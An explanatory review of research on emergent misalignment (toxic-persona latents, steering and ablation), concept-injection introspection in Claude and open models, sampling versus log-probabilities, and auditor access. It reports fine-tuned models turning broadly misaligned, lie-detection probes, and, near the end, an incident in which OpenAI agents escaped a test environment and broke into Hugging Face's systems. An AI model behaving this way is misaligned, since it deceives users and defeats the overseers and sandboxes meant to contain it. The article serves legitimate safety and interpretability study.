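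In a toy model with two-number activations, if the misaligned average is (4, 3) and the aligned average is (1, −1), then $d$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\hat{d}$ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) extends 2 units along this direction. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ moves it to (5, 5), which extends 7 units. Ablation moves (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0 units, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

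Steering the original Qwen model with the direction made it misaligned. Ablating the direction made the fine-tuned model, and two other fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model, more aligned. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of bad behaviour.

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model, so such tests need a control. When Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its initial training, 2.8% of replies were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. Ablating a misaligned model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned replies from 21% to 10%, so the direction contributes to the misbehaviour but doesn't account for all of it.

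### What OpenAI found in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues began with no particular direction in mind. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each of GPT-4o's activations from a few dictionary entries, each of them a direction:

$$h \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

The dictionary had 2.1 million entries, called *latents* or features, and at most 64 of the numbers $a_i$ could be nonzero for any token. Because so few are active at once, a single latent often represents something a person can recognise. Researchers work out what a latent represents after training, by reading the texts on which it is most active, rather than choosing the concepts in advance.

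OpenAI trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's base model, then used it to compare the chat model before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data were insecure code and wrong advice in eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. Wang and colleagues ran both versions on 44 questions and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of replies incoherent.

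The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Six of the other nine were at least loosely related to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Steering away almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) says that steering can be a "blunt instrument", with some replies breaking off or becoming incoherent.

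OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character because that makes the examples more likely, and the character then behaves badly in other situations too. When OpenAI rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for giving wrong answers, the model sometimes referred to itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy persona", which also supports this explanation.

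A follow-up from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activity had fallen. The one with the largest drop is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models tested. Many of the latents that could repair a misaligned model this way caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model, so losing the assistant's usual character is probably only part of the cause.

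### One mechanism or two similar descriptions?

| | Qwen (Soligo and colleagues) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Harmful advice | Insecure code and wrong advice |
| Activations compared | Misaligned and aligned replies | The model before and after fine-tuning |
| What the search produced | One general direction, plus some for specific behaviours | Ten latents, mostly toxic or sarcastic |
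| Change that caused misalignment | Adding the direction to the original model | Adding a latent's direction to the original model |
| Change that reduced it | Ablating the direction | Steering the opposite way |
| Who can repeat it | Anyone with suitable hardware | OpenAI |

Someone who knew only the Qwen result could have correctly predicted that GPT-4o would contain a direction that can both cause and suppress the behaviour. But this prediction was fairly safe because, as Wang and colleagues note, earlier researchers had controlled sentiment and refusal with a single direction. Finding one for misalignment in both models is therefore only modest evidence that they work the same way inside.

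Two directions with similar effects aren't necessarily the same, even within one model. Drake and Eberstadt built a second direction in Qwen2.5-32B from a description of an evil character, without using their misalignment data. It too caused broad misalignment but overlapped only modestly with the first. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the overlap between a direction in Qwen and one in GPT-4o, because that would require activations from both models.

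The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from studying open models with the kind of tool OpenAI used. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in all the models tested, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Both lists closely resemble OpenAI's. However, most of the 200 features that changed most had no obvious connection to alignment, and the researchers sorted the features by hand when OpenAI's categories were already well known.

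The strongest evidence against it concerns insecure code, the data that started all this. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted directions from open models fine-tuned on different datasets and measured how closely they aligned, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice scored 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. They then tried to repair the model trained on medical advice:

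| Direction ablated | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.3% |

The second repair more than tripled the misbehaviour. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic persona latent was active in every misaligned model, including the one trained on insecure code.

This difference may come from the models or from the methods. A difference of averages includes everything that separates two groups of replies, whereas a sparse autoencoder can isolate one component that several fine-tuned models share. OpenAI also found that the pattern of active latents was most unusual in the insecure-code model. Running a sparse autoencoder on both Olmo models would help settle the question. Computing differences of averages in GPT-4o would also help, but only OpenAI can do that.

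The training method complicates the comparison further. Drake and Eberstadt found that Qwen2.5-32B gave 3.4% misaligned replies after LoRA training on insecure code but only 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's fine-tuning service as full fine-tuning. If they are right, full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o but not this Qwen model. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did misalign the Qwen model, with about 22% of replies misaligned, so the discrepancy may be limited to code.

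The two June 2025 studies describe the same kind of mechanism, in which fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model that researchers can turn up or down. They don't establish that it is the same thing in both models, and for insecure code, later evidence suggests it may not be.

### Is it really a persona?

Li and colleagues dispute the idea, suggested by the word "persona", that the whole model switches character. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning questions in the original model's activations. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by about half. When they simply instructed models to be evil, distance made no consistent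 difference.

This is good evidence that emergent misalignment is less consistent than a complete change of character would be. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account, which requires only that certain features become more active, and they could do so more on some questions than on others.

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. All four models in their study shifted this way. They could only look for an internal cause in Qwen3-235B, where the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer directions than before. That the same happened in GPT-4o is an assumption, but it is better supported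 than usual because GPT-4o at least showed the matching behaviour.

Even some of the behavioural findings are in doubt. Wang and colleagues made a misaligned GPT-4o behave normally again with just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes similarly quick repairs but attributes them largely to the length of the replies in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Nobody seems to have checked whether length also explains the GPT-4o result. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason such narrow data has such broad effects "remains contested".

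### What only OpenAI could establish

Outside researchers were able to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o without access to its internals because OpenAI sold fine-tuning for the model. But they could not show that any internal feature of GPT-4o caused the misalignment. Any such claim based on Qwen models would have been an extrapolation, no matter how many of them they studied.

OpenAI also learned things from the internals that the replies did not show. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written text gave replies that counted as misaligned, but the latent's activity stayed low. Wang and colleagues concluded that these models probably had a different problem,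 linked to general incoherence.

Outsiders also have less control over training. On open models, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the model during training and found that stopping early usually prevented misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

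Open models let researchers look for cases where an explanation fails. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. This should have protected the model, but misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. A company that adopted this safeguard because the direction controls behaviour in a finished model could make its product worse. OpenAI recommends the open-weight models of Turner and colleagues to other researchers.

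The newest closed model in these outside experiments is GPT-4.1, which in mid-2026 was still the largest frontier model that OpenAI let the public fine-tune. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will stop existing ones from starting new training on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API, along with every fine-tuned version of them. After that, outsiders will be able to repeat only the Qwen half of this comparison unless OpenAI makes special arrangements.

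## Introspection in Claude and attempts to repeat it in open models

Much recent research on introspection starts from an experiment that outside researchers can't run on a closed model, because it requires changing the model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and found that some of them could sometimes report the change, most often Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Other researchers have had to look for the same ability in open-weight models, with mixed results.

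### Injecting a thought into Claude

Lindsey tested whether a model can report its internal state by putting a known concept into its activations and checking whether its report changed to match. The report alone proves little, because the model's training data contain many descriptions of people's thoughts, and it can write a plausible one whatever its activations are.

Lindsey made a vector for "bread", for example, by recording Claude's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for the same request about other words. He added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer while Claude processed a question and wrote its answer. In the prompt, he told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

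A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before or while naming the concept, because a model with a strong enough vector added will start writing about the concept anyway. In one failure, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injection, which it could have inferred from its own text.

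Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, with 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when he injected at the best strength about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Several controls address simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". Random vectors led it to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the usual strength. Lindsey also worried that the model might report an injection just to have a reason to mention the concept. When told it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected no injection, the model still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials.

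Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, clearly mattered. The base models gave many false alarms and did no better with an injection than without. For some older models, versions trained to avoid refusals did better than the standard ones, but some of these versions also gave many false alarms. Lindsey cautions that the Claude models differ in too many ways to show what causes the differences in their results.

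### A null result on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher tried to repeat the experiment in 2026 on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, but the Llama model was a reasonable stand-in for a large closed model with assistant training.

The researcher used two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", with five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt. Each combination was run 20 times, for 400 trials in total, plus 80 without an injection. The injections were at layer 84 of 126, to match the depth that worked in Claude. A newer Claude model judged the replies by Lindsey's criteria and found no successes and no false alarms. At low strengths the text was coherent but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths Llama named it in gibberish such as long runs of "caps caps caps". Trying finer steps in strength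 and three other layers (70, 90 and 100) didn't help.

The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, probably from how it shapes Claude's Assistant character, together with the scale of the largest Claude models. If so, Llama would be a poor stand-in for Claude in research on introspection.

The 400 trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many used an injection strength that was too low or too high, and they covered only two concepts, which could easily both be ones that Llama rarely detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection of "trees" 97% of the time but never reported one of "monuments". The researcher also ran Llama at reduced numerical precision to save money and used different injection software from Anthropic's,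 and names both as possible causes of the null result.

### The same Llama at other layers

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did find an effect in Llama 3.1 405B. They tested 821 concepts (including Lindsey's 50) at eight layers and four strengths, for a total of 26,272 trials. Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent replies when they injected at layer 30, but in only 4.3% at layer 70. The independent researcher got the null result at layers 70 to 100, having assumed that the depth that worked in Claude would also work in Llama, which it apparently doesn't.

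The table compares the main results. The two Qwen rates come from different layers, each the best for that measure. The Gemma rows use a lower strength than the one that worked best on the ordinary model, because removing the refusal direction made the model less coherent at higher strengths.

| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | 20% or more | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
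| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Lederman and Mahowald scored Llama and Qwen more generously than Lindsey would have. They excluded incoherent replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, and instructed their grader to be very lenient, for instance by accepting "cold" for "snow". The null result is probably wrong about detection, but Llama could still be well below Claude on the full set of criteria.

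Llama and Qwen were much better at reporting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's, whatever the concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that continued steering later pushes some replies towards the right word. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct ones often came much later. Lindsey's data show a possible sign of the same pattern in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, where "apple" was one of the two most common guesses in false alarms.

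### A "yes" that generated text hides

All of these figures come from generated replies, which can miss a weak signal. If an injection raises the probability of "yes" from 1% to 10%, the most likely answer is still "no", so a researcher who records only the most likely answer will see no effect. The log-probabilities would show the increase.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come through stored activations from the earlier text. They set the start of the reply to "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. In one condition, they also gave the model a document that explained how a language model could have access to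 its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.41 |
| Question and document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 4.41 |

Researchers would need about 39,000 generated answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the first row with statistical significance. Injection also moved the answers to unrelated factual questions by up to 0.2 percentage points, so the first row alone is no evidence of introspection, but the second row is much harder to dismiss.

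Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at earlier layers into word probabilities in the same way the model converts those at its last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. Even when these models denied an injection, the injection had often multiplied the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers by 10 to 1,000.

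The logit lens requires access to a model's internals, and Claude's API doesn't even return log-probabilities. Lindsey's 20% figure comes from generated replies, so it may understate what Claude's activations contain, and only Anthropic can check whether it does.

Which prompt brings out the signal also depends on the model. With the explanatory document, accuracy (averaged over trials with and without an injection) rose to 70% in the 32B Qwen and 89% in Qwen2.5-72B, but fell from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B. A researcher who tuned the prompt on Qwen would have concluded that Llama lacked the ability.

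### Introspection or a reaction to anything odd?

The log-probability of "yes" can also reflect influences other than introspection. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment on Mistral-22B in which steering shifted the answer towards "yes" about equally for the introspection question and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. The researcher who ran it later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer.

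Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original prompt than Lindsey's unrelated ones. They asked the steered models whether a different model had received an injection, which the steered models had no information about. At many layers, the models answered "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves. At the layers where the two rates differed most, Qwen still gave some absurd answers. In one setting, it claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel that it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so a tendency to say "yes" explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

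In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection, that the injection trials in Lindsey's experiment are also the only unusual ones, so a model could succeed by reacting to anything odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included text in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Claude's pattern on the original test, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had been manipulated. Even when they could give a separate answer for prompt manipulation, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test can't establish introspection in the strong sense, in which a model represents facts about its own states. Lindsey doesn't claim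 to have demonstrated such representations directly.

It is unknown whether Claude would also fail this test. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected while they read it. This shows that the injection didn't overwrite the text, but it doesn't show that Claude could tell a concept planted by a prompt from one planted in its activations. Outsiders could run the prompt-only trials on Claude through its API, but they couldn't run injection trials for comparison.

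### Why a replication might fail

A null result on an open model could mean that the model really differs from Claude, perhaps because of its scale or post-training, or that the experiments used different methods.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different method | Changing the layers, concepts and scoring produced an effect in the same Llama | Run one protocol on Claude and Llama, searching all layers in both |
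| Different post-training | Base models fail in both the Claude and Gemma families | Inject concepts into copies of Claude from before and after each training stage |
| Different scale | Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters show an effect | Compare Claude models of different sizes with the same training |
| Something else, such as training data or architecture | Little direct evidence | Give Claude's and Llama's base models the same post-training |

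Differences in method are the best-supported explanation for the null results. The second of these, from Singh and colleagues, also supports it. They found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the same model a question that described the injection, and its accuracy was 55%, close to chance. Accuracy rose to between 79% and 94% when they added any of five documents, including one about gardening.

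Post-training matters too, but it doesn't have to be Anthropic's. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer publishes copies of the model from each stage of training. The base model and the next version, which had learned to imitate good replies, both gave many false alarms. The ability appeared after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a widely used method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. When the team repeated this stage, preference data from any single subject area was enough to produce at least a weak effect.

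The same work suggests how post-training might also hide the ability. In Gemma, certain features favour the answer "no" by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. Resetting the "no" features to their usual values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing the direction behind refusals raised detection about sixfold (see the table of results) but also caused some false alarms. Perhaps Anthropic's training weakens these denials in Claude. This would explain Claude's higher success rate without any difference in the underlying ability, but nobody has published a search for these features in Claude. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, but the team worked mainly on Gemma because the necessary analysis tools were publicly available for it.

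Scale alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since Gemma 3 27B shows an effect with a fifteenth of the parameters of the Llama model in the null result. Success also did not closely follow capability among the Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1.

API customers can't run the tests in the last column, which require changing Claude's activations and, in most cases, access to unreleased versions of the model. Outsiders can still settle the disagreement about Llama by running "love" and "all caps" at layer 30, with and without the reduced precision. Without releasing Claude's weights, Anthropic could also run Llama through the same code, prompts and grader that it used for Claude, which would show whether the remaining gap in naming concepts is real.

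### Self-examination in Claude and ChatGPT

*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports consistent patterns in how three frontier models, including Claude and ChatGPT, write when asked to examine themselves at length. It then uses Llama and Qwen as stand-ins to look for the internal basis of such writing.

In both open models, a direction in the early layers distinguishes self-examination from other writing. In Llama, steering along this direction also changed how introspective the output was, by an average of 0.59 standard deviations. Some words the models used when examining themselves corresponded to measurable properties of their activations. For instance, "loop" appeared alongside activations that resembled earlier ones, and "shimmer" alongside activations that varied more in size. This correspondence disappeared when the same words were used in text about other subjects.

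The paper establishes a causal role for the direction only in Llama and states that Qwen "awaits causal steering experiments". Extending the findings to Claude and ChatGPT is a larger step, because the study has no activations from either. Llama and Qwen also developed vocabularies that tracked different properties, so even if Claude's words do track something in its activations, the Llama results can't show what "shimmer" would refer to when Claude writes it.

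## Ways to measure the closed model itself

Researchers only need a stand-in if they can't get the measurement from the closed model. Sometimes they can get it by asking the model the same question many times. Otherwise they depend on the company, which could release more data, give selected outsiders access, run experiments for them or publish the weights of a related model.

### Counting repeated answers

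Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$, and a researcher asks the question $n$ times and counts how often the answer appears. Each reply adds 1 or 0 to the count, with variance $p(1-p)$. If the replies are independent, the standard error of the estimated probability is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rare answer, what matters is the error relative to $p$. Writing $r$ for SE divided by $p$ and solving for $n$ gives

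$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% requires $n$ = 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.01), or 999,900 samples. A million samples would contain the answer about 100 times, and a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10.

| Probability of the answer | Samples for a 10% relative error | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.03 |
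| 10% | 900 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | 312 |

The costs assume a 100-token prompt and a one-token reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the GPT-4.1 prices used here as $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

Measuring one rare answer is affordable, but most studies need thousands of measurements. Chlenski and colleagues had each model answer 27,516 shortened BoolQ prompts. At 200 tokens per prompt, one request for each would cost about 17 dollars. Sampling 1,000 answers per prompt instead of reading the log-probabilities would cost about 17,000 dollars and produce worse data. For an answer with probability $p$, the standard error of log-odds estimated from $n$ samples is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. With 1,000 samples, that is about 0.1 if the model gives its preferred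 answer 90% of the time, but 1.0 if it does so 99.9% of the time. On the prompts where GPT-4.1's log-odds go beyond 30, the other answer has a probability below 1 in 10 trillion, so it would almost certainly never appear in the samples. If an answer never appears in $n$ samples, we can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about $3/n$.

Chauvin and colleagues show that a single request gives much more information about a model when it returns log-probabilities. To detect changes to the model behind an API, they repeatedly sent it the letter "x" and averaged the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. In tests on open models, this method distinguished slightly altered models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a method that used sampled replies. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $146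 with sampled replies.

Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes a later method that needs only text output. It searches for short prompts for which the model's first output token varies between samples, because even a small change to the model then shifts how often each token appears. This costs more than tracking log-probabilities but works on nearly any API.

Researchers can use either method to decide when to repeat a comparison between a stand-in and its target, which addresses part of the versioning problem, but neither method identifies what changed. Both are also worth running on the stand-in if another company hosts it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosts declined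 to give details.

### Why sampling fails for sentences

The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Estimating the probability of "The dog barked." with a 10% relative error would take about 2.2 million samples at its invented log-probability of −10. "The dog meowed.", at −16, would take about 890 million, and a 25-token sentence with an average surprisal of 3 per token would take more than $10^{34}$.

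If researchers sampled each token separately, with the earlier words held fixed, the numbers of samples needed for successive words would add up instead of multiplying. A word with a probability of 1% needs about 10,000 samples. But this method requires a model that continues a given text, and chat models reply to it instead. Asking a chat model to "write a sentence" and waiting for the right one doesn't help, because that measures how often the model gives the sentence in response to that request. Sampling is therefore no substitute for an open model in research on grammar or reading times.

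### Reasoning models

Sampling has a smaller disadvantage relative to log-probabilities when the closed model is a reasoning model. Log-probabilities from one run would reflect only that run's chain of reasoning. Each repeated run draws a new chain, so counting the answers directly estimates each answer's average probability over all chains, even if the company hides the reasoning.

Log-probabilities would still make each run more informative, but often not by much. Let $q$ be the probability of answer B given a particular chain, and $p$ its average over all chains. The variance of a single counted answer splits into two parts:

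$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(q) + \text{E}[\,q(1-q)\,]$$

The first part comes from differences between chains, and the second from the choice of answer at the end of a chain. Averaging $q$ over several runs removes only the second part. If half the chains lead to B with 99% probability and half with 1%, the total is 0.25 and the second part is 0.0099, so log-probabilities would reduce the number of runs needed by about 4%. If every chain led to B with 50% probability, a single run would be enough. A model that almost always gives the answer its reasoning reached is close to the first case.

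The drawback is cost, because each sample includes a full chain of reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b used over 20,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. At GPT-4.1's output price, a chain of that length costs 24 cents. Estimating a probability near 50% to within about 5 percentage points would take a hundred runs and cost $24. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a million runs would cost $240,000.

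### Releasing part of the numbers

A company could also return less precise log-probabilities. Rounding them to the nearest 0.1 typically puts the probability off by about 3%. For an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, matching that precision by sampling would take about 12 million replies. Even rounding to the nearest whole number, which gives errors of about 30%, is as precise as sampling roughly 120,000 replies. Whole-number rounding would be too coarse for small attributions, but good enough to see whether one answer is far more likely than another.

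Adding random noise is a weaker safeguard, because a user can average the noise out over many requests unless the company limits requests or fixes the noise for each prompt. Neither measure helps language researchers if the API still returns log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. A rounded total log-probability for each sentence the user supplies would help them more, and would reveal much less than 20 values at every position.

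A company could instead limit log-probabilities to its older models, as Google in effect does by still returning them for Gemini 2.5. Chauvin proposes that providers return them especially for open-weight and non-frontier models, "where model stealing isn't a threat". Stealing is clearly not a threat to open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts, and only 23% of them returned log-probabilities.

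The security argument for withholding log-probabilities is weaker for older closed models. Log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, which its successor may share, and can help reconstruct a hidden prompt. But withholding them leaves much of the risk in place. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders can use ordinary API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a competing model on its replies. Releasing rounded log-probabilities for a model two generations old probably adds little risk, and that risk shrinks as the design ages.

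Researchers could measure the older model itself, but it would still be a stand-in for the current one.

### Access for researchers and auditors

The third way to limit the release is by user. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) describe black-box access, where auditors can only send queries and read the output, white-box access to weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and internal test results. They argue that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas overly broad access could harm a company's competitive position or help attackers.

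Structured access, which Bucknall and Trager discussed in 2023, is a possible compromise. The company keeps the weights, and outsiders use an interface to run some of the tools that need the model's internals. NDIF already offers something similar for open-weight models, so this is technically feasible, but a company would have to restrict what users can read out.

European rules refer to access for evaluators without settling what it includes. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies that sign must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which they match to three levels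 of access:

| Standard in the Code | Proposed model access | Proposed information |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Queries and output only | Minimal |
| State of the art | Some internals, such as log-probabilities or activations | Substantial |
| More innovative | Full, including activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive |

On this reading, which is only a proposal by five researchers, a company could satisfy the Code with text output alone for a minor update. Charnock and colleagues found that in practice evaluators often get only text, sometimes with the model's reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to do their work. Two outside groups, Apollo and AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

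All of this is for evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities. A linguist who needs surprisal must rely on the companies' academic programmes, which mostly offer free use of the ordinary product. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes open to academic researchers in September 2026, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Of those six, three grant credits, two grant seats (user accounts), and one, for life scientists, offers a mixture. Credits make sampling cheaper but don't change what data the API returns.

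Even ordinary access can be slow to arrive. Lavinda, a chemist, received a workspace with 25 seats and asked the university's IT department for the approval its policy required. After 18 days, the department still hadn't given a substantive answer. This is a single case, reported by the applicant, but a delay that long uses up a good part of a short grant. Six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access would last.

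Goyal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, varying the number of labelled transcripts and what the probe could see. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With the hidden layer closest to the output, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added at most 0.01 each on average. An auditor might therefore need access to only one hidden layer, which is far easier for a company to grant than the full weights.

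That advantage mostly disappeared on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used in training to 0.67 on other types. In one test, where a model under pressure chose an answer it would not normally give, the probes did best with log-probabilities and slightly worse when hidden layers were added.

For other audits, access to internals hardly matters. Goyal and colleagues also estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is an average of outputs. A researcher should therefore check whether more queries would be enough before negotiating for access to internals. However, every large model in the study was open-weight,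 so applying its findings to audits of closed models also relies on stand-ins.

Access after an incident can be narrower still. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

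### Asking the company to run the experiment

A company can also run outsiders' code on its own model and send back only the results. For a reading-time study, it could compute the surprisal of every word, fit the statistical model and return a single number for how much surprisal improved the fit, which would reveal almost nothing about the closed model's design. Researchers could use the same arrangement to study questions that currently depend on stand-ins, such as whether the directions for bad advice and insecure code overlap in GPT-4o. The company would mainly need to provide staff time.

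OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a partial precedent. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then asked outside experts to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled very urgent. It added training data on laboratory protocols, built a new test of that skill and tried stronger software around the model.

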